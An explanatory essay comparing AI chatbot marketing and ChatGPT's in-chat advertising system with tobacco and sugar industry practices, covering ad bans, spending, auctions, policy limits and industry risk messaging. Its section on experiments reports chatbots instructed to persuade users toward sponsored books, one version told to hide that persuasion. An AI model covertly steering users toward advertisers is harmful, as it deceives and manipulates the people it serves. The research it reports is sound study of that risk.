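The American ban on broadcast cigarette advertising, which began in January 1971, covered only television and radio. Cigarette companies had spent 61% of their promotional budgets there in 1970. By 1975 they were spending seven times as much on newspapers as before and eleven times as much on billboards and other outdoor advertising. Their total spending was about the same after inflation, and sales had grown from 534 billion cigarettes to 603 billion, partly because there were more adults. The ban may even have helped sales, because broadcasters had been required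 to air anti-smoking messages alongside the commercials and mostly stopped airing them once the commercials ended.

Saffer (2003), in *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption*, gives a second reason why partial bans did little: each extra dollar of advertising has less effect than the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry's first $100 million of advertising sells 10 billion extra cigarettes, the next $100 million sells 3 billion, and the third sells none. Banning a third of the advertising would then change nothing, while banning all of it would cut sales by 13 billion. This would also explain why many older studies found no effect from advertising, since they measured small changes in national spending when it was already so high that the last dollars made hardly any difference.

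Later research is less clear about partial bans. Blecher's *The impact of tobacco advertising bans on consumption* (2008) added 30 developing countries to the comparison and found that limited bans also reduced smoking, according to *The impact of tobacco control policies on smoking initiation*. In January 2025, BMJ Group reported on a pooled analysis of 16 studies, mostly of partial bans, which found that people living under a ban had 20% lower odds of smoking and a 37% lower risk of taking it up. If a quarter of adults would otherwise smoke, 20% lower odds means that about 21% would smoke under a ban.

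These estimates may be too high, because most of the studies were observational and governments that ban advertising often raise tobacco taxes around the same time. Four earlier reviews, summarised in *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects*, found no clear fall in smoking from advertising bans. The pooled analysis also found no effect on quitting, which makes sense if advertising mainly recruits new smokers, since dependent smokers buy cigarettes without being reminded.

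### What AI companies spend and promise

OpenAI began its first large brand campaign for ChatGPT in September 2025, when the product already had more than 700 million weekly users, according to SiliconIndia's *OpenAI Launches First Big Brand Campaign for ChatGPT* (2025). Before that, the company had advertised mainly around big events, such as the Super Bowl that February.

Spending has since grown quickly. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Perplexity together spent an estimated $333.6 million on US television advertising in 2025, up 43% in a year, and $426 million on digital advertising, more than triple the 2024 figure, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Eyes 60-Second Super Bowl Ad as AI Competition Heats Up* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, AI brands spent $424 million on advertising in the United States, according to figures from the market-research firm Sensor Tower in Marketing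 Brew's *Advertisers have spent $1.3 billion on digital ads touting AI* (2026). The cigarette companies spent less than that in all of 2022, excluding their discounts and allowances.

Marketing Brew (2026) also published television spending for each company. The figures cover scheduled television, not streaming.

| Company | 2025 | 1 January to 20 April 2026 | What its advertisements offer |
|---|---|---|---|
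| Google | $190.5 million | $81.7 million | A mother and son use Gemini to picture their new home |
| Meta | $65.7 million | $64.2 million | AI as a tool for athletes |
| OpenAI | $65.5 million | $64.9 million | Help with cooking, exercise, travel and building things |
| Microsoft | $61.1 million | $34.4 million | Copilot as an "everyday AI companion", its 2024 Super Bowl slogan |
| Anthropic | $16.5 million | $21.1 million | Help with hard problems, and no advertisements in the chat |

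Most of these advertisements sell a pleasant way of life, as Marlboro's did. In one of OpenAI's, ChatGPT supplies a recipe to impress a date, and the campaign features young people, who make up much of ChatGPT's consumer base, according to Campaign Asia's *OpenAI launches new ChatGPT campaign inspired by everyday moments*. Unlike Marlboro's cowboy advertisements, the recipe advertisement shows something the product can do.

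Companies that sell companion apps make promises that are harder to keep. Replika describes its product as always on the user's side. In 2025 a start-up called Friend spent more than $1 million on posters in the New York subway for its chatbot pendant, which the company said would never cancel dinner plans. Many passengers wrote insults on the posters. Companies also advertise companion apps on social media, and in 2024 *Wired* found about 29,000 advertisements for explicit "AI girlfriends" in Meta's advertising library.

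### Free access, student offers and default installation

Advertising is probably a small part of what AI companies spend to win users. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a reported 35 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users paid for its Plus or Pro plans in October 2025, which leaves about 765 million who did not. If serving each of them cost OpenAI $1 a year, the free service cost more than all five companies' television and digital advertising combined. Under the earlier guesses of five hours of use a month at 10 cents an hour, each would have cost $6 a year.

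AI companies also offer discounts, as cigarette companies do. ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan with lower limits, costs $8 a month in the United States and about $4.40 in India, where OpenAI began offering a free year of it in November 2025. Students get some of the best offers. In spring 2025, OpenAI gave American and Canadian university students two free months of ChatGPT Plus, long enough to cover their final exams. Google then offered American students its paid AI plan free until the end of the following academic year. Students have little money, but they have a lot of work that a chatbot can do, and in a few years many will have employers who can pay for one.

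Default installation resembles the cigarette companies' payments for shelf space. In April 2025, a Google executive testified in an antitrust case that the company was paying Samsung every month to install Gemini on its phones. The court later barred Google from making such deals exclusive but allowed the payments. Microsoft added Copilot to its household Office subscriptions in January 2025 and raised the price, and Meta put its assistant inside WhatsApp. Gemini gained many users from its place in Google's other products, according to reporting cited by The American Bazaar (2026), and by May 2026 it had 28% of the market for AI assistants. Installing an assistant doesn't make anyone use it, but it removes the small effort of finding one and signing up.

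### Products that attract minors

Children seem to come to chatbots mostly through friends and the products themselves, not through advertisements aimed at them. Pew found that 64% of US teenagers use chatbots, a share that would be hard to explain by a few months of television commercials.

Some AI products clearly appeal to children. Character.AI allowed users as young as 13 and offered characters from films and cartoons, most of them created by other users. In September 2025 Disney demanded that the company remove Disney characters, and two months later the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added a flirtatious anime character to its Grok app, which Apple's App Store listed as suitable for 12-year-olds. Google opened Gemini that year to children under 13 who had a parent's permission, and told parents about its controls and filters.

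A familiar character can attract a child as a cereal-box mascot does, and the company benefits even if an unpaid user created the character. Whether the company meant to attract children matters less than it did with Joe Camel, because the company can see from its own records which characters are popular. The case against Gemini for children is weaker because the product requires a parent's consent and has educational uses, whereas no parent could sensibly let a child smoke.

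### Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it planned to test advertisements in ChatGPT. On 4 February, four days before the Super Bowl, Anthropic released four commercials that made fun of the idea, two of them for broadcast during the game. Their slogan was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." In one, a man asks for fitness advice and gets a sales pitch for insoles that will make him taller.

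Sam Altman called Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials "clearly dishonest" and said that the company "serves an expensive product to rich people", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). He had a point about honesty, because OpenAI had already said that advertisements would be separate from ChatGPT's answers, and the commercials showed them inside the answers. His point about price was weaker, because Claude has a free version. According to Sensor Tower figures reported by Nolan (2026), only 13% of Claude's users pay, although that is the highest share in the industry.

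Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* promises that Claude will show no sponsored links and that advertisers will not influence its answers. The company argued that even clearly separate advertisements would give it a reason to maximise the time people spend with Claude and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. The promise is a policy that Anthropic can change, and the company wrote that it would be open about its reasons if it ever needed to revisit the decision.

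Anthropic's "no ads" campaign is also product advertising. Fortune (2026) reported that Mark Ritson, a marketing journalist, called it the first effective brand strategy in AI. Scott Galloway, a marketing professor, pointed out that OpenAI could not easily answer it after choosing to sell advertisements. Cigarettes have also been sold on what they leave out. Natural American Spirit cigarettes were truthfully advertised as "additive-free", but in 2000 the Federal Trade Commission made the manufacturer state in its advertisements that this did not mean a safer cigarette. The comparison is only partly fair to Anthropic, since leaving out advertisements does remove one reason to prolong conversations. But someone who hears "no ads" may assume that the company gains nothing from heavy use, when a subscription business still gains if heavy use keeps people subscribed.

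After the Super Bowl, Claude's daily users rose by 11%, compared with 2.7% for ChatGPT and 1.4% for Gemini, according to BNP Paribas figures in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Got 11% User Boost from Super Bowl Ad*. Claude started from a much smaller base. If ChatGPT had 20 times as many daily users as Claude before the game, it gained about five times as many people.

Claude averaged 49,200 downloads a day from Super Bowl Sunday to the following Tuesday, up from 37,400 over the previous three days, according to estimates by the research firm Appfigures reported in ContentGrip's *Claude’s no-ads message goes viral after Super Bowl jab at ChatGPT*. That is about 35,000 extra downloads. A 30-second ad slot cost around $8 million, so Anthropic paid more than $200 for each extra download, not counting any later effect.

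The later effect may have been much larger. *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (Ariel, 2026), a later Appfigures article, puts downloads at 62,000 a day before the campaign and 225,000 at their peak on 17 February. Appfigures attributes the increase to press coverage and word of mouth, which Altman's reply surely helped. But Anthropic also released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, in the week of the campaign, so the commercials can't explain the whole increase.

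Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's App Store before the campaign, according to Fortune (2026). It reached first place only at the end of the month, after OpenAI replaced Anthropic in a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The dispute also led many people to uninstall ChatGPT. Claude's share of the US market grew from 5% in December to almost 14% by May, but nobody has measured how much of that growth came from the commercials, the new model or the Pentagon dispute.

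### What limits on product advertising would do

Use of all three chatbots rose after the Super Bowl, which suggests that AI advertising does more than move people between brands. But ChatGPT reached 700 million weekly users with little advertising, largely because people found it useful and told each other about it. Banning television commercials for chatbots would probably reduce their use by less than comprehensive advertising bans reduced smoking.

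AI companies could also get around such a ban more easily than cigarette companies got around the one in 1971. They could spend the money on longer free trials or on payments to phone makers and popular video creators. OpenAI is already buying far more podcast advertising, according to Radio Ink's *OpenAI, Auto Brands Power Podcast Spending Gains in Q3* (2026). Limits might have more effect on companion apps, which have fewer users, are not part of office software, and offer a product many people would not think to look for.

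One objection is that free access is a form of advertising. On this view, OpenAI promoted ChatGPT heavily before 2025 by handing out hundreds of millions of free samples, and word of mouth spread because the samples worked. Usage limits fit the comparison well, because people get used to the product before the company asks them to pay for more. Student offers fit it even better, since the free period ends after students have had months to make the chatbot part of how they work.

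Free access does recruit users, and an advertising ban that exempted it would be as partial as the 1971 American ban on broadcast cigarette ads. But a free cigarette is worth little to a company unless the smoker goes on to buy more, whereas most people who use ChatGPT for free never pay and can keep using it. Ending free chatbots would also take a tutor or a translator away from people who can't afford $20 a month, while hardly anyone lost anything of value when the United States ended free cigarette samples.

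## Advertising inside chatbots

The closest precedents for in-chat advertising are television, search engines and social media, since cigarette packets don't carry other companies' advertisements. Television stations and social networks can show more ads to people who stay longer. A search engine earns most from people who are about to buy something, and doesn't need them to stay after they click an ad. Even so, in a 1998 paper, two years before Google started selling ads, its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

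### From "last resort" to 89 countries

In 2024 Sam Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a "last resort" for OpenAI. By late 2025 the company was building an advertising system. Altman's "code red" in December paused the work, according to PPC Land, but only for a few weeks. On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free plan and on the $8 Go plan.

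OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February. Advertisers had to commit at least $200,000 and paid $60 per thousand views. In May, OpenAI let advertisers buy ads themselves online and pay per click instead, according to its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). It extended the ads to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, then to several larger markets including Britain and Japan, and in August to 31 European countries. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

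The format of the ads has also changed. At first each ad was a single labelled box below an answer. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has since tested boxes that hold several advertisers. In October OpenAI announced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a larger change, a September test of "Sponsored Agents", in which someone who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with a chatbot that the advertiser sponsors.

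### What other AI companies do

Google shows ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and in AI Mode, a conversational version of search. Microsoft shows them in Copilot and earlier showed them in Bing Chat. Both companies take these ads from campaigns that advertisers already run on their search engines, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a guide for marketers. Coinlive reported that Google had not put ads in its separate Gemini app as of spring 2026.

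A company can profit from a private conversation without putting ads in it. Meta, for example, uses what people type or say to its assistant to choose the ads they see on its social networks, except in the UK, the EU and South Korea. It has said it won't use conversations about health, politics or sexual orientation for this purpose, but *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) says it is unclear how Meta will separate out those topics. Women interviewed for that study worried that AI companies would use their questions about sexual and reproductive health to sell them things.

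Amazon began placing sponsored products in its own shopping assistant, Rufus, in 2024. It kept OpenAI's assistant out of its product catalogue but became the top retail advertiser in ChatGPT. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Amazon Owns the Buyer, OpenAI Owns the Moment* that on 10 September 2026 Amazon also began selling ChatGPT ads to other businesses through its ad-buying service. OpenAI still decides which ad appears.

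Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from xAI's Grok, which would put the advertising inside the answer. Perplexity, an AI search company, introduced sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024 but later gave up advertising altogether.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

Suppose a woman on the free plan asks ChatGPT which tent would suit a family of four. A tent maker has already set the most it will pay for a click and written a "context hint", which describes in up to 280 characters the conversations where its product might be relevant. Advertisers can't reserve an exact phrase. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* recommends starting with a maximum of $3 to $5 a click.

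The advertising system turns the woman's conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), then uses these to find ads with a similar meaning. A language model trained for the purpose then processes the conversation and suggests candidate ads, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). If she has left personalisation and memory switched on, the system can also draw on her recent chats and facts ChatGPT has stored about her. Further checks remove ads that break OpenAI's rules, have used up their budgets or seem unlikely to interest her.

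The remaining ads enter what OpenAI calls a relevance-weighted second-price auction. In the usual form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. In a made-up example, the tent maker bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9 and scores 2.7, while a car company bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4 and scores 2.0. The tent maker wins and, if the woman clicks, pays about $2.22, the bid that would have matched the car company's score. An advertiser with a less relevant product can still win by bidding enough.

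After a last check for unsuitable ads, ChatGPT shows the winning ad below its answer, labelled "Sponsored", with a neutral introduction written by a separate model. If the woman clicks and buys the tent, the shop can report the sale to OpenAI through code on its website or directly from its own records. OpenAI uses these reports to choose later ads. The tent maker sees totals such as views, clicks and sales, but not her conversation.

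OpenAI runs advertising on separate models and code from those that write the answers. This makes it harder for an advertiser's bid to change an answer directly, but advertising could still influence answers gradually. If OpenAI A/B tested two versions of ChatGPT and kept the one that earned more from advertising, the chatbot's answers could drift towards shopping even if the two systems never exchanged data. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, and it says it optimises answers only for helpfulness.

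### The limits and who checks them

In its January 2026 announcement, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers and that it would never sell users' data to advertisers. It said users would be able to turn off personalisation. It also said it would not show ads to people who said they were under 18 or who it predicted were under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health or politics.

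OpenAI has since loosened some of these limits. It first described the test as one for logged-in adults, but by May American advertisers could reach people who weren't logged in, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. OpenAI identifies minors from the age information on their accounts and from age prediction where it is available. A 15-year-old who doesn't log in has no account to check and may well see ads. In its February launch post, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI also promised guardrails against narrow targeting. By August it was offering "custom audiences", which on other advertising platforms usually means a list of specific people the advertiser wants to reach.

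OpenAI has also narrowed its rule on health. *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, bars ads from conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, rather than from all conversations about health. Approved American advertisers can now promote dental care, supplements, medical tests and some cosmetic procedures.

The November rules are more detailed than the January ones on emotional topics. OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations that involve grief, loneliness, relationship distress or serious money trouble, and out of those that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, such as using it in place of human support. If OpenAI enforces this last rule well, it earns no advertising money from the conversations that look most like dependence, but still pays for the computing. A tobacco company, by contrast, earns most from its most dependent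 customers. But the rule applies to individual conversations, so someone who depends on ChatGPT for company can still see an ad when they ask it for a recipe.

Outsiders have checked a few of these promises. Jason Snyder, a lawyer for the advertising technology trade body NAI, looked at ChatGPT ads in May 2026 for *Advertising in AI Chatbots*. The ads he describes were labeled and separate from the answers, but one lacked the link to an explanation of how ads work. He also objected that terms in OpenAI's rules at the time, such as "emotionally reliant contexts", were too vague. Three of the NAI's members work with OpenAI on advertising, so one would expect a sympathetic review.

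SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing software, tested a large set of shopping-related prompts and found that ChatGPT showed ads on about 26% of them. All the ads appeared below the answer, according to Search Engine Land. About 14% of the ads had no real connection to the prompt, and the share was more than half for prompts about relationships, news and politics. Those ads didn't necessarily break OpenAI's rules, since a question about dating apps is not relationship distress. But a system that so often misjudges the subject of a conversation may also misjudge whether the person is vulnerable. ChatGPT also showed healthcare ads about ten times as often as Google's AI Mode, according to SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*.

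OpenAI is also developing pilots in which two measurement companies, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, will evaluate where its ads appear. This is mainly for advertisers, who don't want their brands next to upsetting conversations. None of these checks covers the most important promise, that ads don't affect the answers. Researchers could test that by asking the same shopping questions thousands of times from accounts with and without ads, and comparing how often the answers recommend current advertisers.

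### Experiments with ads inside the answer

Most of the research is about chatbots that promote products in their own answers, which OpenAI says it doesn't allow. In the largest experiment, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. One in five of the books each person saw, chosen at random, was sponsored. Some people used a search page that put sponsored books at the top. Others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The chatbot either listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions, or tried to persuade people to choose them.

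A second study added two versions of the persuasive chatbot. One labelled the sponsored books and warned people about them in advance, and the other was told to hide what it was doing.

| How sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| At the top of a search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
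| Chatbot persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed nothing scored zero. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, and the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% could be due to chance. Persuasion had a very large effect, which the warning and labels did not reliably reduce, perhaps because the chatbot kept arguing for the labelled books. Hiding the persuasion weakened its effect, but only 15% of that group said they had noticed any bias.

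The persuasive chatbots praised sponsored books and played down the others with caveats or dull descriptions. People were especially likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had played down the others. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't control which tactics the chatbots used. The five models were about equally persuasive, including one from Anthropic, which promises to keep ads out of Claude. Whether a chatbot pushes products depends more on its operator's instructions than on which company trained the model.

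It is less clear that the people who chose sponsored books were worse off. They could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded did not do so significantly more often than the others. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had genuinely convinced them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cautions against using such results to measure how much people benefited from their choice. In every group most people preferred the dollar, so the test could easily have missed a moderate loss. The books also came from lists of readers' favourites, and someone steered towards a popular novel loses much less than someone steered towards an expensive loan. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade.

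In an earlier experiment on trust, *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot for about half an hour. The chatbot had no ads, unlabelled ads in its answers, or the same kind of ads with a "Sponsored" link. About half the people with the link did not notice it, and only a handful clicked it. People rated the answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the answers with no ads. When the ads were labelled, people found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive.

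This result gives companies an incentive to choose the deceptive version of the product, because it got better ratings than the honest one. It also complicates OpenAI's report in March that ads had no effect on its measures of trust and that few people dismissed them. Users might trust ads they noticed and found acceptable, or they might not have paid the ads much attention. Tang and colleagues used older models and put an ad in every answer where it was even slightly relevant, so people might be even less likely to notice occasional ads.

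Neither experiment tested a labelled ad in its own box below an independent answer. The closest comparison, the chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, had little effect. Sponsored Agents are more like the persuasive chatbots, though anyone who clicks on an ad has good reason to think they are talking to a seller. The agents may still sell effectively. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) cites a review of 121 randomised trials that found AI models as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour.

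### Steering purchases and prolonging conversations

In-chat advertising could harm users by steering them towards things they wouldn't otherwise buy, or by giving the company a reason to make conversations longer or more personal. Steering can do harm in a single short conversation, for example by persuading someone to take out a bad loan, whereas cigarettes do most of their damage through repeated use. The incentive to prolong conversations is closer to the incentives of tobacco and social media companies.

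The strength of that wish depends on whether advertisers pay for views or clicks. In March, Wired's *I Asked ChatGPT 500 Questions* found that about one in five questions in new conversations brought up an ad. At that rate, someone who asks 20 questions in an hour would see four ads. At the launch price of 6 cents a view, those ads would earn OpenAI 24 cents, more than the 10 cents of computing in the earlier example. But if advertisers paid $3 a click and one view in 200 led to a click, the same four ads would bring in an average of 6 cents, and OpenAI would lose money on the hour.

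Most campaigns now use payment by click or by sale, which gives OpenAI less reason to prolong ordinary conversation and more reason to bring people to the point of buying. EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* reports that, according to OpenAI, only about 20% of its weekly users show "commercial intent". OpenAI also appears to have more ad space than advertisers want, and while that space goes unsold, longer casual conversations are worth very little to the company. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that it has signed deals with two advertising technology companies to use up the surplus.

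This makes OpenAI's promise that it does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" more believable, because keeping it costs the company little at the moment. But the promise doesn't cover how often people come back, which OpenAI tracks and set a target for in late 2025. Someone in the habit of asking ChatGPT about every purchase may use it for only a few minutes a day and still be one of its most profitable free users.

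Advertising also rewards more revealing conversations. A person who types "tent" into a search engine reveals much less than one who tells ChatGPT about their children, their budget and the trip they have planned. Chatbots often ask follow-up questions, and the replies can improve both the answer and the choice of ad. Questions can also steer people. A shopping assistant that asks how much the user cares about a phone's camera, but never about its battery, will tend to recommend phones with good cameras. *Selective Elicitation* studies this possibility with simulated shoppers, so it can't show how often real people would be steered this way.

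ChatGPT users can limit the information the advertising system has about them by turning off personalisation or deleting their advertising data. People on the free plan can also turn ads off, but they then get fewer free messages a day, which makes this option least practical for those who use ChatGPT most.

### Alcohol, gambling and food

Public-health researchers worry that chatbots will carry ads for harmful products and that those ads will be unusually effective. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) argues that an ad is likely to be more influential beside personal guidance than beside something a person is browsing. It also argues that advertising rewards platforms for attention-holding content, which is often misleading or bad for health, and that voluntary restraint by platforms has repeatedly failed. The argument about attention applies better to social media, because ChatGPT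 writes its own answers and OpenAI earns little from a long conversation that doesn't lead to a purchase. The argument about restraint is stronger, because OpenAI soon relaxed some of its limits on advertising.

For now, OpenAI does not accept ads for alcohol, tobacco, vaping, cannabis or gambling. It also keeps other ads out of conversations about gambling and conversations where people ask how to smoke, vape or drink alcohol, or ask for material promoting these activities. The ban also covers the page an ad links to, so a food-delivery company can't link its ad to a page selling beer. These rules prohibit the alcohol-delivery ad in the earlier example, aimed at someone who wants to wind down after a stressful day. A casino hotel can still advertise its rooms if gambling isn't the focus of the ad.

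Unhealthy food is a larger gap in OpenAI's rules, because its lists of banned and restricted ads don't mention sugary drinks, sweets or fast food. OpenAI welcomes ads for household and consumer goods, and its own illustrations of ChatGPT ads include hot sauce, enchilada kits and grocery delivery below requests for recipes. None of these is especially harmful, but a soft-drink company could bid for the same space. The experiments in which food ads made children eat more are only a rough guide to the effect of ads in ChatGPT, since OpenAI tries not to show ads to children.

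OpenAI forbids ads for diet pills and for health products that exploit people's worries about their bodies, but WeightWatchers already advertises in ChatGPT and gained new customers there for about 15% less than through search ads, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). A weight-loss programme may be good for many of the people who join it. The risk is that an ad will reach someone who has just told a chatbot that they hate how they look, when they are easy to sell to. OpenAI's rules are supposed to keep ads out of such conversations, and whether they do depends on how well its software recognises them.

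### Whether ads widen access

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it pays for people who can't subscribe. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, said in Davos in January that the company's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’*, 2026). The argument has some force, because until 2026 subscribers, business customers and investors paid for free users' computing, and investors won't do it forever.

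Tobacco companies could not argue that advertising gave people free access to something useful, but commercial television could. For decades it gave poor households news and entertainment that they might not have paid for. A student who gets free help with algebra and sees an occasional ad for headphones is probably better off.

Advertising pays for access unevenly because advertisers pay most to reach people with money to spend. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned about $68 from each user in the United States and Canada, and less than $6 from each user in Asia and the Pacific. If ChatGPT's ads follow the same pattern, they will cover the cost of free users in Ohio long before they cover the cost of free users in Bangladesh, where a $20 monthly subscription is a much larger share of people's income. OpenAI could use profit from users in richer countries to pay for users in poorer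 ones, as Facebook did, but it would not have to.

The argument also doesn't explain why people on OpenAI's paid Go plan see ads. Nor does free access have to depend on advertising, since Anthropic offers a free version of Claude without ads, though to far fewer people and with its own usage limits. The University of Sydney article suggests treating AI as public infrastructure, which would mean that taxpayers cover at least some of the cost. A public chatbot would avoid the conflict of interest with advertisers, but a government would then have to run or fund a service that people ask about politics, and many of them might trust that less than a chatbot that carries ads.

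## What the companies say about the risks of their products

Cigarette companies denied for decades that smoking was dangerous, while the heads of several AI companies say openly that AI could cause a catastrophe. They say much less about how a chatbot might affect someone who talks to it for hours a day.

### How cigarette makers answered the evidence

By 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and a team led by Ernst Wynder had used condensed cigarette smoke to cause tumours in mice. That December the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

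John Hill, who ran the firm, had given up smoking for his health. He doubted that advertisements would restore confidence, because people know that advertisers serve their own interests. His staff chose to take control of the science rather than attack scientists personally or simply declare cigarettes safe. They began by looking for researchers who already doubted the link with cancer, as Brandt describes in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*.

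On 4 January 1954 tobacco companies published the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers*, a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They called the mouse experiments inconclusive and said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. They wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." They also promised to pay for research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity".

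Some of what the tobacco companies said about the risks of smoking was accurate. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, a ruling against the industry, a federal judge found that between 1953 and 1964 scientists had not yet reached a consensus (Kessler, 2006). But she also found that in the 1950s the companies began a joint campaign to deny a link between smoking and disease that they recognised in their own documents. They misled people by using real disagreement among scientists to hide what they had come to believe.

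According to the Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), the research committee's first head, Clarence Cook Little, publicly questioned the evidence, and the industry paid for studies meant to divert attention from cigarettes. Cigarette consumption dipped in 1953–54 and then rose sharply. The Frank Statement may have contributed to the rise, but so did a lot of ordinary advertising.

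The tobacco companies took the same approach to addiction. Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote in a July 1963 memo that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 the heads of the big tobacco companies each told Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* prints the memo beside their testimony. The public learned of the memo because a man who worked for one of the company's law firms stole it, according to Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*. In 1998 several tobacco executives told Congress that nicotine was addictive or that smoking caused disease, Nautilus reports.

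### Sugar, fat and the 1967 review

The sugar industry started funding research before the tobacco industry did. It set up the Sugar Research Foundation in 1943, and in 1954 the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, moved to the new tobacco committee, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. Tobacco companies may have learned about funding research from the sugar industry, although food companies later learned from tobacco companies how to design and sell products.

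In the 1960s scientists disagreed about whether sugar or saturated fat did more to cause heart disease. In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation agreed to pay nutrition researchers at Harvard to review the evidence. It paid $6,500, roughly $50,000 in 2016 dollars. A foundation executive set the review's aim, supplied articles and saw drafts. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review in 1967. In it, the researchers played down the evidence against sugar and recommended changing the fat and cholesterol in people's diets. They did not disclose the foundation's funding, and the journal did not yet require them to.

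Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz found the correspondence and published it in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2016. They argued that the reviewers had judged studies implicating sugar more harshly than those implicating fat, and that the industry had helped shape the scientific debate for decades.

The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer disagreed in *Science* in 2018, pointing out that companies routinely paid for nutrition research in the 1960s and that the Harvard researchers already believed fat was the main problem. The American Heart Association had advised at-risk people to eat less saturated fat in 1961, four years before the foundation commissioned the review. The historians are probably right that American dietary advice would have been much the same without the $6,500. Even so, the foundation got a favourable review in a leading journal by paying people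 who were likely to write one, and readers had no way to know about the payment.

The foundation's handling of a less famous study was closer to what the tobacco companies did. In 1968 it began paying for an experiment at the University of Birmingham that fed sugar to rats. Early results suggested a possible link with bladder cancer. The foundation stopped funding the experiment in 1970 and never published the results, according to a 2017 article by Kearns, Glantz and Dorie Apollonio. The Sugar Association, the foundation's successor, replied that the project had been late and over budget.

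### AI executives who warn about AI

On CBS's *60 Minutes* on 16 November 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he talks about the dangers of AI to avoid ending up like the cigarette or opioid companies. He said "they knew there were dangers, and they didn't talk about them", and did not prevent them. In the same programme, he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years, and his staff described tests of whether the company's models could help someone make a biological weapon.

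In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tobacco executives, by contrast, spent decades publicly disputing that smoking caused disease.

There are three common explanations for these warnings: the executives mean them, the warnings advertise how powerful the technology is, or they draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. All three can be true at once, since a person can sincerely believe something that is also good for business.

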